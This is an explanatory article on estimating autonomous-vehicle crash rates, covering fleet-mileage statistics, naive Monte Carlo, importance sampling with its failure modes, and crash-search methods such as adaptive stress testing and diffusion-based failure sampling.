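# Rare-event estimation for testing autonomous vehicles with generative scenario models

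## Why can a crash rate not simply be measured by driving?

Rare-event estimation is a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events that ordinary sampling almost never produces. Testing autonomous vehicles requires it because crashes are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reports that American drivers in 2013 had 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A vehicle that drives about as well as a person will travel so far between fatal crashes that a few months of test drives cannot establish its death rate.

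Researchers have mostly used simulation instead. They build a generative scenario model, a computer model that learns from recordings of real traffic and produces similar traffic. They deliberately make that traffic more dangerous, test the vehicle in it, and correct the results to account for the added danger. This correction can go wrong in more than one way. A simulated crash can look entirely realistic without indicating how often such crashes happen. An estimate can also be right on average for the simulated traffic but wrong for real traffic if the two differ.

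### The parts of a test

The vehicle under test is the autonomous vehicle, or its driving software alone, whose safety the test is meant to measure. Every other road user is a background agent, usually simulated. An episode is one run from a starting scene to a crash or a set limit, such as 400 metres of highway.

A scenario is a short situation with a few background agents and one main interaction, such as a car cutting in ahead. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scenarios from environments by scale. An environment covers more road, time and road users, and scenarios arise in it unscripted. A naturalistic driving environment (NDE) is simulated traffic in which agents' behaviors occur as often as they do in real driving data.

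A test runs in closed loop when the scene responds to what the vehicle under test does. If the vehicle brakes hard, the simulated driver behind has to react, and may fail to. In a plain replay of recorded traffic, that driver would follow the recorded path whatever happened in front. Closed-loop testing matters for crash rates because how a vehicle drives partly determines the dangers it meets. Liu and colleagues point out that a vehicle that lingers in a neighbour's blind spot faces more cut-ins.

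The crash rate is the probability of a crash per episode or per mile. Liu and colleagues write an episode as x = [s(0), u(0), u(1), …, u(k)], where s(0) is the starting state of all the vehicles and u(k) is the set of actions that the background agents take at time step k. If P(x) is the distribution of episodes in the NDE and A is the event of a crash, then

crash rate = P(A) = E[P(A | x)], with x drawn from P(x).

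A crash rate depends on both the vehicle and the traffic around it, so the same software can have different rates in different cities. The rate also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. According to the robotaxi company Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

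### From clean miles to billions of miles

Suppose a vehicle has a probability F of crashing in any given mile, the same for every mile. It gets through n miles without a crash with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean miles wants to rule out a rate of F or worse. At 95% confidence, n must be so large that a vehicle with rate F would have had such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

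The last step uses ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small F, ln(1 − F) ≈ −F. The required distance in miles is therefore about three divided by the rate per mile. For the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, this is 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

This is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate when deaths do occur. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, it must drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing the improvement, and about 11 billion to have an 80% chance.

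The same arithmetic is far kinder to commoner events, as these figures from Kalra and Paddock show, all at 95% confidence:

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, rate no worse than human | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

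Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion. Showing an improvement of 5% instead of 20% would take 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous". They also treated the human rate as exactly known, which makes their figures optimistic. That rate changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

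### What fleet mileage can measure by now

Ten years later, by the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The total at the end of March was a little over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so its fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, roughly nine times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet.

This is enough to measure common outcomes. Compared with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The published differences imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes and 80 airbag crashes. By the 1.96/√x rule, the margins are about 14% for the fleet's own injury-crash rate and about 22% for its airbag-crash rate. Estimates for rarer types of crash are still imprecise. For example, Waymo had 9 head-on airbag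 crashes compared with the 13 predicted by the benchmark, a difference that is not statistically significant.

For serious-injury crashes, comparing the fleet with human drivers is easier than measuring its crash rate. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58, which is enough to show that the fleet's rate is lower. But an exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be a fifth of the estimate or nearly three times it.

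Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would involve roughly three deaths. Even if the fleet had no deaths over that distance, it would fall just short of the mileage required by the zero-death rule. At its present pace, the fleet would need more than forty years to reach 8.8 billion miles, and longer to record 96 deaths if it is safer than human drivers.

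The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer miles, 56.7 million. It splits the crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The same journal has since accepted two Waymo studies of how crash risk varies with time and location, according to *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026).

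All of this comes from the company itself, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides one. Autonomous-vehicle companies must report bumps that most human drivers never mention to anyone, so the three researchers read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They put 22% of 736 crashes in that category, including the doubtful ones. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024, with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The judgements are subjective and the mileage still comes from Waymo, but the result is in the same direction as the company's own findings.

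### Where the miles run out

A large fleet's crash record reflects the software that drove the miles. The zero-crash rule assumed a fixed probability F, but every software update may change it. Waymo pools its driverless miles across all releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power, so its crash rate is an average over many versions, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown. A release that ran the entire fleet for a full quarter would collect about 50 million miles, enough to see a fair number of injury crashes but almost certainly too few to draw any conclusions about deaths. Before launch, a release has no driverless miles on public roads. Waymo therefore calls its crash statistics retrospective and uses other methods, including simulation, to decide whether a release is ready.

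A new city poses a similar problem. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a rate measured in one city can't simply be applied to another. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026 without a serious-injury crash. Average human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and roughly one time in seven they would have had none. In the IIHS study, the Austin rate was 4% above the human one, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because there are too few miles, and none of its five cities gets much snow.

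Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types. A developer that has not yet launched a service has no service mileage from which to calculate a rate. For this situation, Liu and colleagues argue for a third-party test before large-scale deployment. The test would treat the vehicle as a black box and estimate its crash rate in simulated traffic.

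### Counting crashes in simulation

Simulated driving is cheap and injures no one, so the simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate billions of miles. This method, called naive Monte Carlo, draws ordinary episodes from the NDE, runs the vehicle under test through each, and counts the crashes. If p is the true crash rate per episode and n is the number of independent episodes, the estimate is the fraction of episodes that end in a crash, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). The confidence interval extends z standard deviations to either side of the estimate, where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%.

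An interval of plus or minus 0.001 would be useless if p were 0.00001, so testers set their precision relative to the estimate. The relative half-width β is half the confidence interval divided by the estimate, and the test stops when β falls below a chosen value:

β = z·√((1 − p)/(p·n)), and therefore n = z²(1 − p)/(p·β²).

With p = 0.00001 per episode, 90% confidence and β = 0.3, n = 2.706 × 0.99999 / (0.00001 × 0.09), or about 3 million episodes, of which about 30 end in a crash. When p is small, the number of crashes needed hardly depends on p, but the number of uneventful episodes between crashes grows as p falls. A vehicle ten times safer takes ten times as many episodes to test, and halving β takes four times as many. Kalra and Paddock's formula for miles is the same, with a rate per mile in place of p.

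In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tested a driving model in simulated two-lane highway traffic, in episodes of 400 metres. Its crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per episode. Estimating that rate by naive Monte Carlo to a relative half-width of 0.3 took 190 million episodes, or about 47 million simulated miles. The formula predicts the same number of episodes at 90% confidence. The estimate covers only one version of the software on one kind of road. Each mile would take far more computation in a simulator that also had to generate camera images for every moment.

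Feng and colleagues call this difficulty the "curse of rarity", and Liu and Feng devoted a 2024 paper to it. They compare it with the older "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of possible situations as a problem gains variables. Machine learning has coped with very large spaces, such as the roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible states of the board game Go. But every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which gives a program something to learn from. Nearly all driving ends without a crash, so it provides little information about crashes.

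The rarity of crashes hampers learning as well as measurement. Suppose a developer trains a neural network to control background agents and rewards it when the vehicle under test crashes. With a crash rate of 0.00001 per episode, only about one in a hundred training batches of 1,000 episodes contains a crash. In the other ninety-nine, the reward is always zero and the network's updates follow noise. A network trained to predict which situations are dangerous has the same shortage of examples. More computing power yields only proportionally more crashes, and each improvement in the vehicle offsets some of that gain by making crashes rarer. The main alternative is importance sampling, which draws dangerous episodes far more often than they occur in ordinary traffic and weights each result to compensate.

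## How can a deliberately dangerous test give the ordinary crash rate?

Importance sampling estimates the ordinary crash rate from a dangerous test by counting each crash for less, according to how much more often the test produces such an episode than ordinary traffic does. Pollsters make the same correction when they interview disproportionately many members of a small group, then count each of them for less in the overall result.

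### Reweighting an average

Let p(x) be the probability of episode x in the NDE, and let I(x) equal 1 if the vehicle under test crashes in x and 0 if it does not. The crash rate per episode, now called μ because p stands for a distribution, is then

μ = Σ I(x) p(x).

Now choose another distribution q(x), the proposal distribution, and both multiply and divide each term by it:

μ = Σ I(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x).

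The right-hand side is also an average, but over episodes from q. The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the likelihood-ratio weight. A tester can therefore run n episodes from q, add up the weights of those that end in a crash, and divide by n:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

If an episode is 5,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary traffic, a crash in it counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. With continuous variables, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the probabilities.

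The division fails wherever q(x) is zero. Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, states that q must be positive wherever I(x)p(x) is positive, which means wherever ordinary traffic can produce a crash. A proposal may omit harmless episodes, but a tester seldom knows in advance which ones are harmless, so the safe choice is to keep q positive wherever p is. If q omits some crashes, the estimate leaves out their share of the crash rate, however long the test runs.

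Under this condition the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test is μ, the crash rate in the simulated traffic. The weights can't correct for a traffic model that makes hard cut-ins half as common as they are on the road.

How far a single test may stray from μ depends on the variance:

Var(μ̂) = (E_q[I·w²] − μ²)/n,

where E_q is the average over episodes from q. One of the two factors of w turns an average over q back into an average over p, so E_q[I·w²] equals E_p[I·w]. That is μ times w̄, the average weight of the crashes that happen in ordinary traffic. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, derive the number of tests needed to bring the relative half-width down to β. In terms of w̄, their formula becomes

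n = (z²/β²) · (w̄/μ − 1).

If q equals p, every weight is 1 and this is the naive Monte Carlo formula. A proposal reduces the number of tests needed by giving low weights to the crashes that make up most of the ordinary crash rate.

If every crash had weight μ, the bracket in the formula would be zero and a single test would give the exact answer. The perfect proposal is therefore q*(x) = I(x)p(x)/μ, which is ordinary traffic restricted to the episodes that end in a crash. Writing it down requires knowing μ, and sampling from it requires already knowing which episodes crash, so practical methods try to approximate it.

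### Hard cut-ins

Suppose a hard cut-in happens in 1 in 10,000 ordinary episodes and causes a crash one time in ten, and nothing else causes crashes. The crash rate is then 0.00001 per episode. The tester uses a proposal in which half of all episodes contain a hard cut-in. Everything else, including how close and fast the cut-ins are, keeps its ordinary proportions.

An episode with a cut-in has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and one without has weight 0.9999/0.5, or almost 2. One test in twenty now ends in a crash, and 0.05 × 0.0002 gives back 0.00001. For 90% confidence and β = 0.3, the same precision as before,

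n = (2.706/0.09) × (0.0002/0.00001 − 1) = 30.07 × 19 ≈ 570.

The 570 tests contain about 29 crashes, nearly as many as the 30 in the 3 million episodes that naive Monte Carlo needs. Fewer tests are enough almost entirely because they skip uneventful driving.

The tester could go further and make every episode include a cut-in. That would need only 270 tests, but q would be zero for all traffic without a cut-in, so the estimated crash rate would be correct only if cut-ins are the sole cause of crashes.

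### A crash that the proposal does not boost

Suppose debris on the road can also cause crashes. It is present in 1 episode in 10,000, never together with a cut-in, and causes a crash one time in ten, as a cut-in does. The true crash rate is now 0.00002. The tester doesn't know about the debris and uses the same proposal, with cut-ins in half of the episodes.

The estimator is still unbiased. Half of the test episodes have no cut-ins, so debris crashes occur in about 1 episode in 200,000, each with a weight of almost 2. Their average contribution is 0.00001, the correct value.

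But a tester who runs 570 episodes has only about a 0.3% chance of seeing a debris crash. In roughly 349 of every 350 such tests, the estimate is about 0.00001, half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single debris crash adds 2/570 to the estimate and makes it about 175 times too high. The average over all 350 tests is correct, but hardly any individual estimate is close to the true rate.

The tester can't detect the problem from the confidence interval, because it is computed from the same 570 results. The interval runs from about 0.000007 to 0.000013, which meets the stopping rule but excludes the true rate. A longer test may be more misleading. With 57,000 episodes the interval is ten times narrower, yet three times out of four the sample still contains no debris crash and the estimate is still half the true rate. By the formula, with w̄ ≈ 1 and μ = 0.00002, the tester needs 1.5 million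 episodes, the same number as naive Monte Carlo, so the proposal doesn't reduce the testing required.

Making both dangers more frequent in the tests solves this problem. If a third of the episodes contain a cut-in, a third contain debris and a third are ordinary traffic, about 420 tests are enough. The table gives the number of tests each proposal needs to reach the same precision.

| Proposal | Only cut-ins cause crashes | Debris causes crashes too |
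|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic (naive Monte Carlo) | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| Cut-ins in half of episodes | 570 | 1.5 million |
| Cut-ins in every episode | 270 | Settles on half the true rate |
| A third cut-ins, a third debris, a third ordinary | 870 | 420 |

Owen recommends such mixtures for systems that can fail in several ways, and mentions an electrical grid with about 5,000 ways to fail. The mixture can include a component for each failure mechanism that makes it more likely to occur, but he notes that this covers only the mechanisms "that we know of".

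Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that the problem extends beyond examples like this one. They take a standard normal variable and count a value as a failure if it lies above a high threshold γ or below −kγ, for a constant k between 0 and 3. The proposal shifts the distribution to centre on γ, so nearly all the failures it samples lie above γ. Unless the sample is enormous, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper failures alone. The true relative error grows exponentially with γ, but the relative error computed from the sample is very likely to grow only polynomially, so the estimator appears efficient.

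Statisticians have made the same complaint about variance-based stopping rules in general. Chatterjee and Diaconis, quoted in R-bloggers' *importance sampling with infinite variance*, object that such a rule will probably indicate convergence by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance and not on the two distributions, although some pairs of distributions need far more samples than others. The same post quotes Owen's warning that very uneven weights can produce a bad estimate together with "a bad variance estimate that masks the problem". Unbiasedness doesn't rule this out, because it is a property of the average over many tests and a developer normally runs only one.

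### Effective sample size

A common check looks at how unevenly the weights are spread. The effective sample size is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single sample carries nearly all the weight. People usually interpret it as the number of ordinary samples that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted samples do.

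A low effective sample size (ESS) can be a sign of a poor proposal, but not always. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. His first proposal makes every task four times as long on average. Out of 10,000 samples, the ESS is 4.9, and one sample has 43% of the total weight. He then lengthens only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, and draws 200,000 samples. The ESS is 7,470, still less than 4% of the sample, but the variance is about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary sampling.

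The debris crash shows the more serious limitation, which is that the ESS depends only on the weights and not on which tests end in a crash. With 570 tests, half with weight 2 and half with weight 0.0002, the ESS is about 285 whether or not debris can cause a crash. Even when cut-ins are the only danger, 285 greatly understates the precision of the test, because the 570 tests are then as precise as 3 million ordinary episodes.

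Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace such failures to the approximations behind the formula. The ESS can never exceed n, although n samples from a good proposal can be worth far more than n ordinary samples, and it can't fall below 1 even when the estimator has infinite variance. In their rare-event example, the proposal equals the ordinary distribution, so the ESS is always n, while the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. They suggest a version that includes the quantity of interest, which for a crash rate means using only the weights of the crashes. In the cut-in test, that version gives about 29, one for each crash. A single debris crash in the sample would lower it to about 1, a clear warning. But if the sample contains no debris crash, it stays at 29, because no statistic computed from the weights can reflect a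 kind of crash that never occurred in the test.

### Choosing the proposal

In the cut-in example the tester simply decided to boost one kind of event. Real danger usually varies by degree, and exponential tilting is a standard way to shift a whole distribution toward it. The tester multiplies the ordinary density by a factor that grows with the dangerous variable:

q_θ(x) = p(x) · exp(θx − κ(θ)),

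where θ sets the strength of the tilt and κ(θ) = ln E_p[exp(θx)] makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight is then exp(κ(θ) − θx), so the most extreme cases, which the tilt boosts most, count for least. Tilting often leaves the type of distribution unchanged. A normal distribution stays normal with a new mean, and an exponential stays exponential.

Suppose a danger variable has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the vehicle crashes whenever the variable exceeds 11.5. The probability of a crash is e^(−11.5), or about 0.00001. If the tester tilts the distribution to a mean of 12.5, about 40% of tests end in a crash, and about 460 tests replace the usual 3 million.

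A tester who knew that the crashes began at 11.5 would have little left to estimate. The cross-entropy method finds a suitable tilt from the test results. It looks for the q_θ that is closest to the perfect proposal q*, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The unknown μ enters this problem only as a constant factor, so the search can ignore it. What remains is to choose the θ that maximises

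E_p[I(x) · ln q_θ(x)],

which amounts to fitting q_θ to the crashes alone. The tester runs a batch of episodes from the current proposal, weights the crashes by their likelihood ratios, fits a new proposal to them, and repeats. For an exponential distribution the new mean is just the weighted average of the variable over the crashes.

The first batch will probably contain no crashes to fit. The usual remedy, which Owen calls ingenious, is to lower the threshold temporarily and fit the proposal to the worst results so far. With large batches and the worst tenth of the results each time, the danger variable's mean rises from 1 to 3.3 and then to 8.6. At 8.6, more than a tenth of the tests are crashes, so the next fit uses those crashes and gives a mean of 12.5.

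Such a search can also concentrate on one kind of crash and miss others. Owen runs it on two independent normal variables for ten rounds of 1,000 samples. The method works well when failure requires both variables to exceed 6. When failure requires only one of them to exceed 6, there are two separate failure regions. The single-peaked proposal moves toward one of them, and the estimate is about half the true probability. This is the same mistake as the debris error, but an automatic search produced it.

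A defensive mixture is a partial safeguard. The tester draws a fixed share α of the episodes from ordinary traffic, so no weight can exceed 1/α and the variance cannot be infinite. With α at one half, the variance is at most about double that of naive Monte Carlo, but this bound helps little when naive Monte Carlo needs millions of episodes. The proposal with cut-ins in half of the episodes was in effect a defensive mixture, with no weight above 2, and it still missed the debris.

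### Michigan lane changes

To their knowledge, Zhao and colleagues were the first to use importance sampling with the cross-entropy method to create safety tests for autonomous vehicles. They studied one kind of crash, in which a car changes lanes in front of the vehicle under test and is hit from behind. Their data came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a project that recorded everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Ninety-eight sedans had equipment that measured the distance to other vehicles and tracked the lane markings. The team found 403,581 lane changes in the sedans' records and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap between the two vehicles was closing.

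The team described each cut-in by three numbers, measured when the other car crosses the lane marking: that car's speed, the gap between the two vehicles, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Short gaps and short times are dangerous, so the team modelled their reciprocals, which puts the dangerous cases in the upper tail. They drew speeds from the recorded distribution. For the reciprocal gap, they compared 17 types of distribution and chose a Pareto, whose tail falls off slowly. For the reciprocal time, a Pareto and an exponential fitted almost equally well, so they chose the exponential for simplicity, with a mean that falls as speed rises. They treated gap and time as independent at a given speed, after finding little connection between them in the data.

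The proposal distribution kept the original distribution of speeds and used tilted exponentials for both reciprocals, with a separate tilt for low, medium and high speeds. For the gap's reciprocal, this replaced a heavy-tailed distribution with a lighter-tailed one. That can let the weights grow without limit, but here they stay finite because the model excludes gaps under 0.1 metres.

The vehicle under test was a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The team based the braking on a 2011 Volvo V60 but cautioned that their model might not represent the production system well. They estimated the rates of crashes, moderate-to-fatal injuries (calculated from impact speed), and conflicts, in which the vehicle enters a zone close around the other car. The cross-entropy search found different tilts for different events. For conflicts, whose definition depends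 on distance, it mainly shortened the gaps, while for crashes it mainly shortened the time to collision, which triggers the emergency braking.

Each test stopped at a relative half-width of 0.2 with 80% confidence. The accelerated estimates converged to the same values as naive Monte Carlo on the same traffic model, in far fewer miles:

| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles in the accelerated test | Ratio |
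|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these ratios, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The ordinary distance includes all the driving between lane changes, 7.64 miles for each closing cut-in, while the accelerated distance includes only the cut-in itself, about 70 metres. Importance sampling reduced the number of simulations in the conflict test from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes, which naive Monte Carlo could also do. The 364 simulations also exclude the search for the tilt, which took about ten rounds of 100 lane changes each. The gain is larger for crashes, where importance sampling cut the number of simulations by a factor of roughly 70 if those tests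 were about as long as the conflict tests.

The crash figures imply a rate of about one crash per 150,000 closing cut-ins. A data set of 174,000 would contain about one cut-in that dangerous, so the estimate depends much more on the tails of the fitted curves than on recorded near-crashes. In a follow-up, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017), Huang, Zhao and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, concede that normal driving dominates the fit of a single distribution and may cause large errors in the tail. They instead fit separate pieces to different parts of the range, and report better accuracy and efficiency. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) fits the variables jointly with a mixture of normal distributions, so it doesn't need to assume they are independent.

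Other researchers have changed the proposal. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, used cut-ins from the same Michigan project and objected that the cross-entropy method reveals little about which behavior causes the crashes. Their proposal is a model of an imperfect driver, which can be adjusted to give more or less regard to distance, time to collision and progress. Their search first picks a style of driving, such as cutting in fast and close, and then tunes it. They report a 33% speed-up over the cross-entropy method and lower variance. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the early lane-change work as heuristic and favours mixtures with a component for each region where crashes are most likely.

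All of this depends on a cut-in being simple enough to describe with a few numbers. Zhao and colleagues' lane-changer even holds a constant speed. In a full episode, every background agent chooses an action at every time step, so there may be hundreds of variables to tilt and many more separate ways to crash. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* that the cross-entropy method would then need a prohibitive number of vehicle tests just to find its proposal distribution. They note that earlier work on car-following, which has more variables, had replaced the method with an optimisation that assumes exact knowledge of how the vehicle under test behaves. An outside tester with a black-box vehicle doesn't have that knowledge.

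## Why does finding realistic crashes not show how often they happen?

Many methods for testing autonomous vehicles use a computer to search for crashes. Finding a crash shows that the vehicle can fail in that way, but not how often it does, because the search skips the ordinary driving around the crash. This is true even when the search handles episodes with hundreds of variables and finds crashes that look natural.

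### Four tasks

As before, p(x) is the probability of episode x in ordinary traffic, I(x) is 1 if the vehicle under test crashes in it, and μ is the crash rate per episode. A tester may want to do any of four things:

- **Falsification:** find any episode with I(x) = 1.
- **Finding the most likely failure:** among the episodes with I(x) = 1, find the one with the highest p(x).
- **Failure sampling:** draw crashes in their natural proportions, that is, from q*(x) = I(x)p(x)/μ.
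- **Crash-rate estimation:** calculate μ = Σ I(x)p(x).

We learn little about a car from falsification alone, because some crash is nearly always possible. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that its likelihood is an upper bound on that of any other failure.

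That bound applies to each failure separately, whereas the crash rate is a sum over all failures. Suppose 96 independent standard normal numbers describe the disturbances in an episode. One vehicle crashes when the first number exceeds 3, and another crashes when the length of the whole vector exceeds 3. The most likely crash has the same probability density for both vehicles, because it lies at a distance of 3 from the origin. But the first vehicle crashes in about one in 740 episodes and the second in practically all of them, because the vector's length is usually about 10.

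Failure sampling comes closer to estimating the crash rate μ, because it draws from q*, the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling. But μ cancels out of the relative frequency of two crashes, q*(x₁)/q*(x₂) = p(x₁)/p(x₂), so a sample of crashes shows how common they are compared with each other but not compared with uneventful episodes.

Suppose a search returns 100 crashes, of which 60 follow a cut-in, 30 follow hard braking ahead and 10 are head-on. All three of these traffic models could have produced that set:

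| Traffic model | Cut-in crashes per billion episodes | Braking crashes per billion | Head-on crashes per billion | Crash rate per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| C | 10 | 90 | 900 | 1 in 1 million |

In A and B, the search returned crashes in their natural proportions, but the crash rates still differ by a factor of 100. In C, the search found cut-ins more easily than head-on crashes. The tester can't tell from the 100 crashes which model is right.

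If the tester also knew the density of q* at a single crash, μ would follow at once as p(x)/q*(x). *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) shows how closely the two problems are linked. Let μ(s) be the probability of a crash starting from state s. To sample from q*, the method chooses each disturbance a with probability

p(a | s) · μ(s′)/μ(s),

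where s′ is the state that follows. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the crash's ordinary probability divided by μ at the starting state. An exact sampler of this kind therefore needs the crash probability of every state, including the one that the tester wanted to know. The calculation is manageable for two cars at a T-junction. For five cars, a neural network combines the answers for pairs of cars into an approximation, and the paper leaves the estimate of the overall probability to future work.

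### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure. It treats the simulator as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence, but the decisions belong to the environment and not to the car. At each time step:

1. The search program chooses a disturbance a, such as a pedestrian's movement or an error in a sensor reading.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the vehicle under test respond.
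3. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a crash has occurred.
4. The program receives a reward.

In its usual form, the reward is

- 0 when the vehicle crashes,
- −α − βd when the episode ends without a crash, where d is a distance to the nearest miss,
- log p(a) at every other step.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a crash is the log-probability of the disturbances that led to it. The penalty α is so large that even a very unlikely crash scores better than a safe episode. The distance term gives the program something to improve before it has found its first crash. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then raises the total reward over many episodes. In one of Koren and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a crosswalk from 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, while the program moves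 a single pedestrian and distorts the car's sensor readings.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) needs no knowledge of the car's internal workings, but it does need a probability model for the disturbances, and it can settle on a crash that is only locally the most likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than an earlier search method, Monte Carlo tree search. A tester who took the earlier method's best crash to be the most likely one would therefore have had the wrong bound.

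### Searching a learned traffic model

A program that chooses disturbances one step at a time can produce very odd driving. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes STRIVE, a method that instead searches inside a traffic model trained on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded urban driving. The model converts a short list of numbers for each road user, called latent variables, into a future path. Ordinary paths come from probable values of these variables.

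STRIVE starts with a recorded eight-second scene and keeps the first two seconds. It then adjusts the latent variables of all background agents until one of them hits the vehicle under test. The search minimises the distance to the vehicle while penalising improbable latent values, departures from the recorded scene, driving off the road and collisions between other agents. The traffic model includes a surrogate of the vehicle, which lets the search calculate which adjustments will move the agents closer to a collision with it.

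The penalties for improbable driving barely apply to the background agent that causes the crash. The training data contained no collisions, and Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to produce any under a strong penalty, so they reduced the penalty almost to zero for the agent closest to colliding. That agent's motion still has to follow a simple physical model of a car.

A car driven by a rule-based planner, the software that decides how the car drives, collided in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones. The larger figure is the proportion of starting scenes in which the search found a collision. A better search could raise it without any change to the planner.

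### Sampling failures with a diffusion model

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, attempt the harder task of sampling failures in their natural proportions. Their method, DiFS, uses a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into a sample by removing noise in many small steps. It works as follows:

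1. Draw disturbances from ordinary conditions, simulate them, and score each run by its robustness, for example the smallest gap between two cars.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate disturbances for any requested robustness.
3. Request values between the current threshold and a failure, simulate the results, and lower the threshold to the level that the worst half of these runs reach.
4. Retrain the model on the low-robustness runs collected so far, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

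DiFS moves its threshold much as the cross-entropy method does, but it skips that method's step of weighting crashes by their likelihood ratios before fitting the next proposal. DiFS uses the ordinary probabilities only in the first batch, so if later rounds produce too many crashes of one kind, no step corrects the imbalance.

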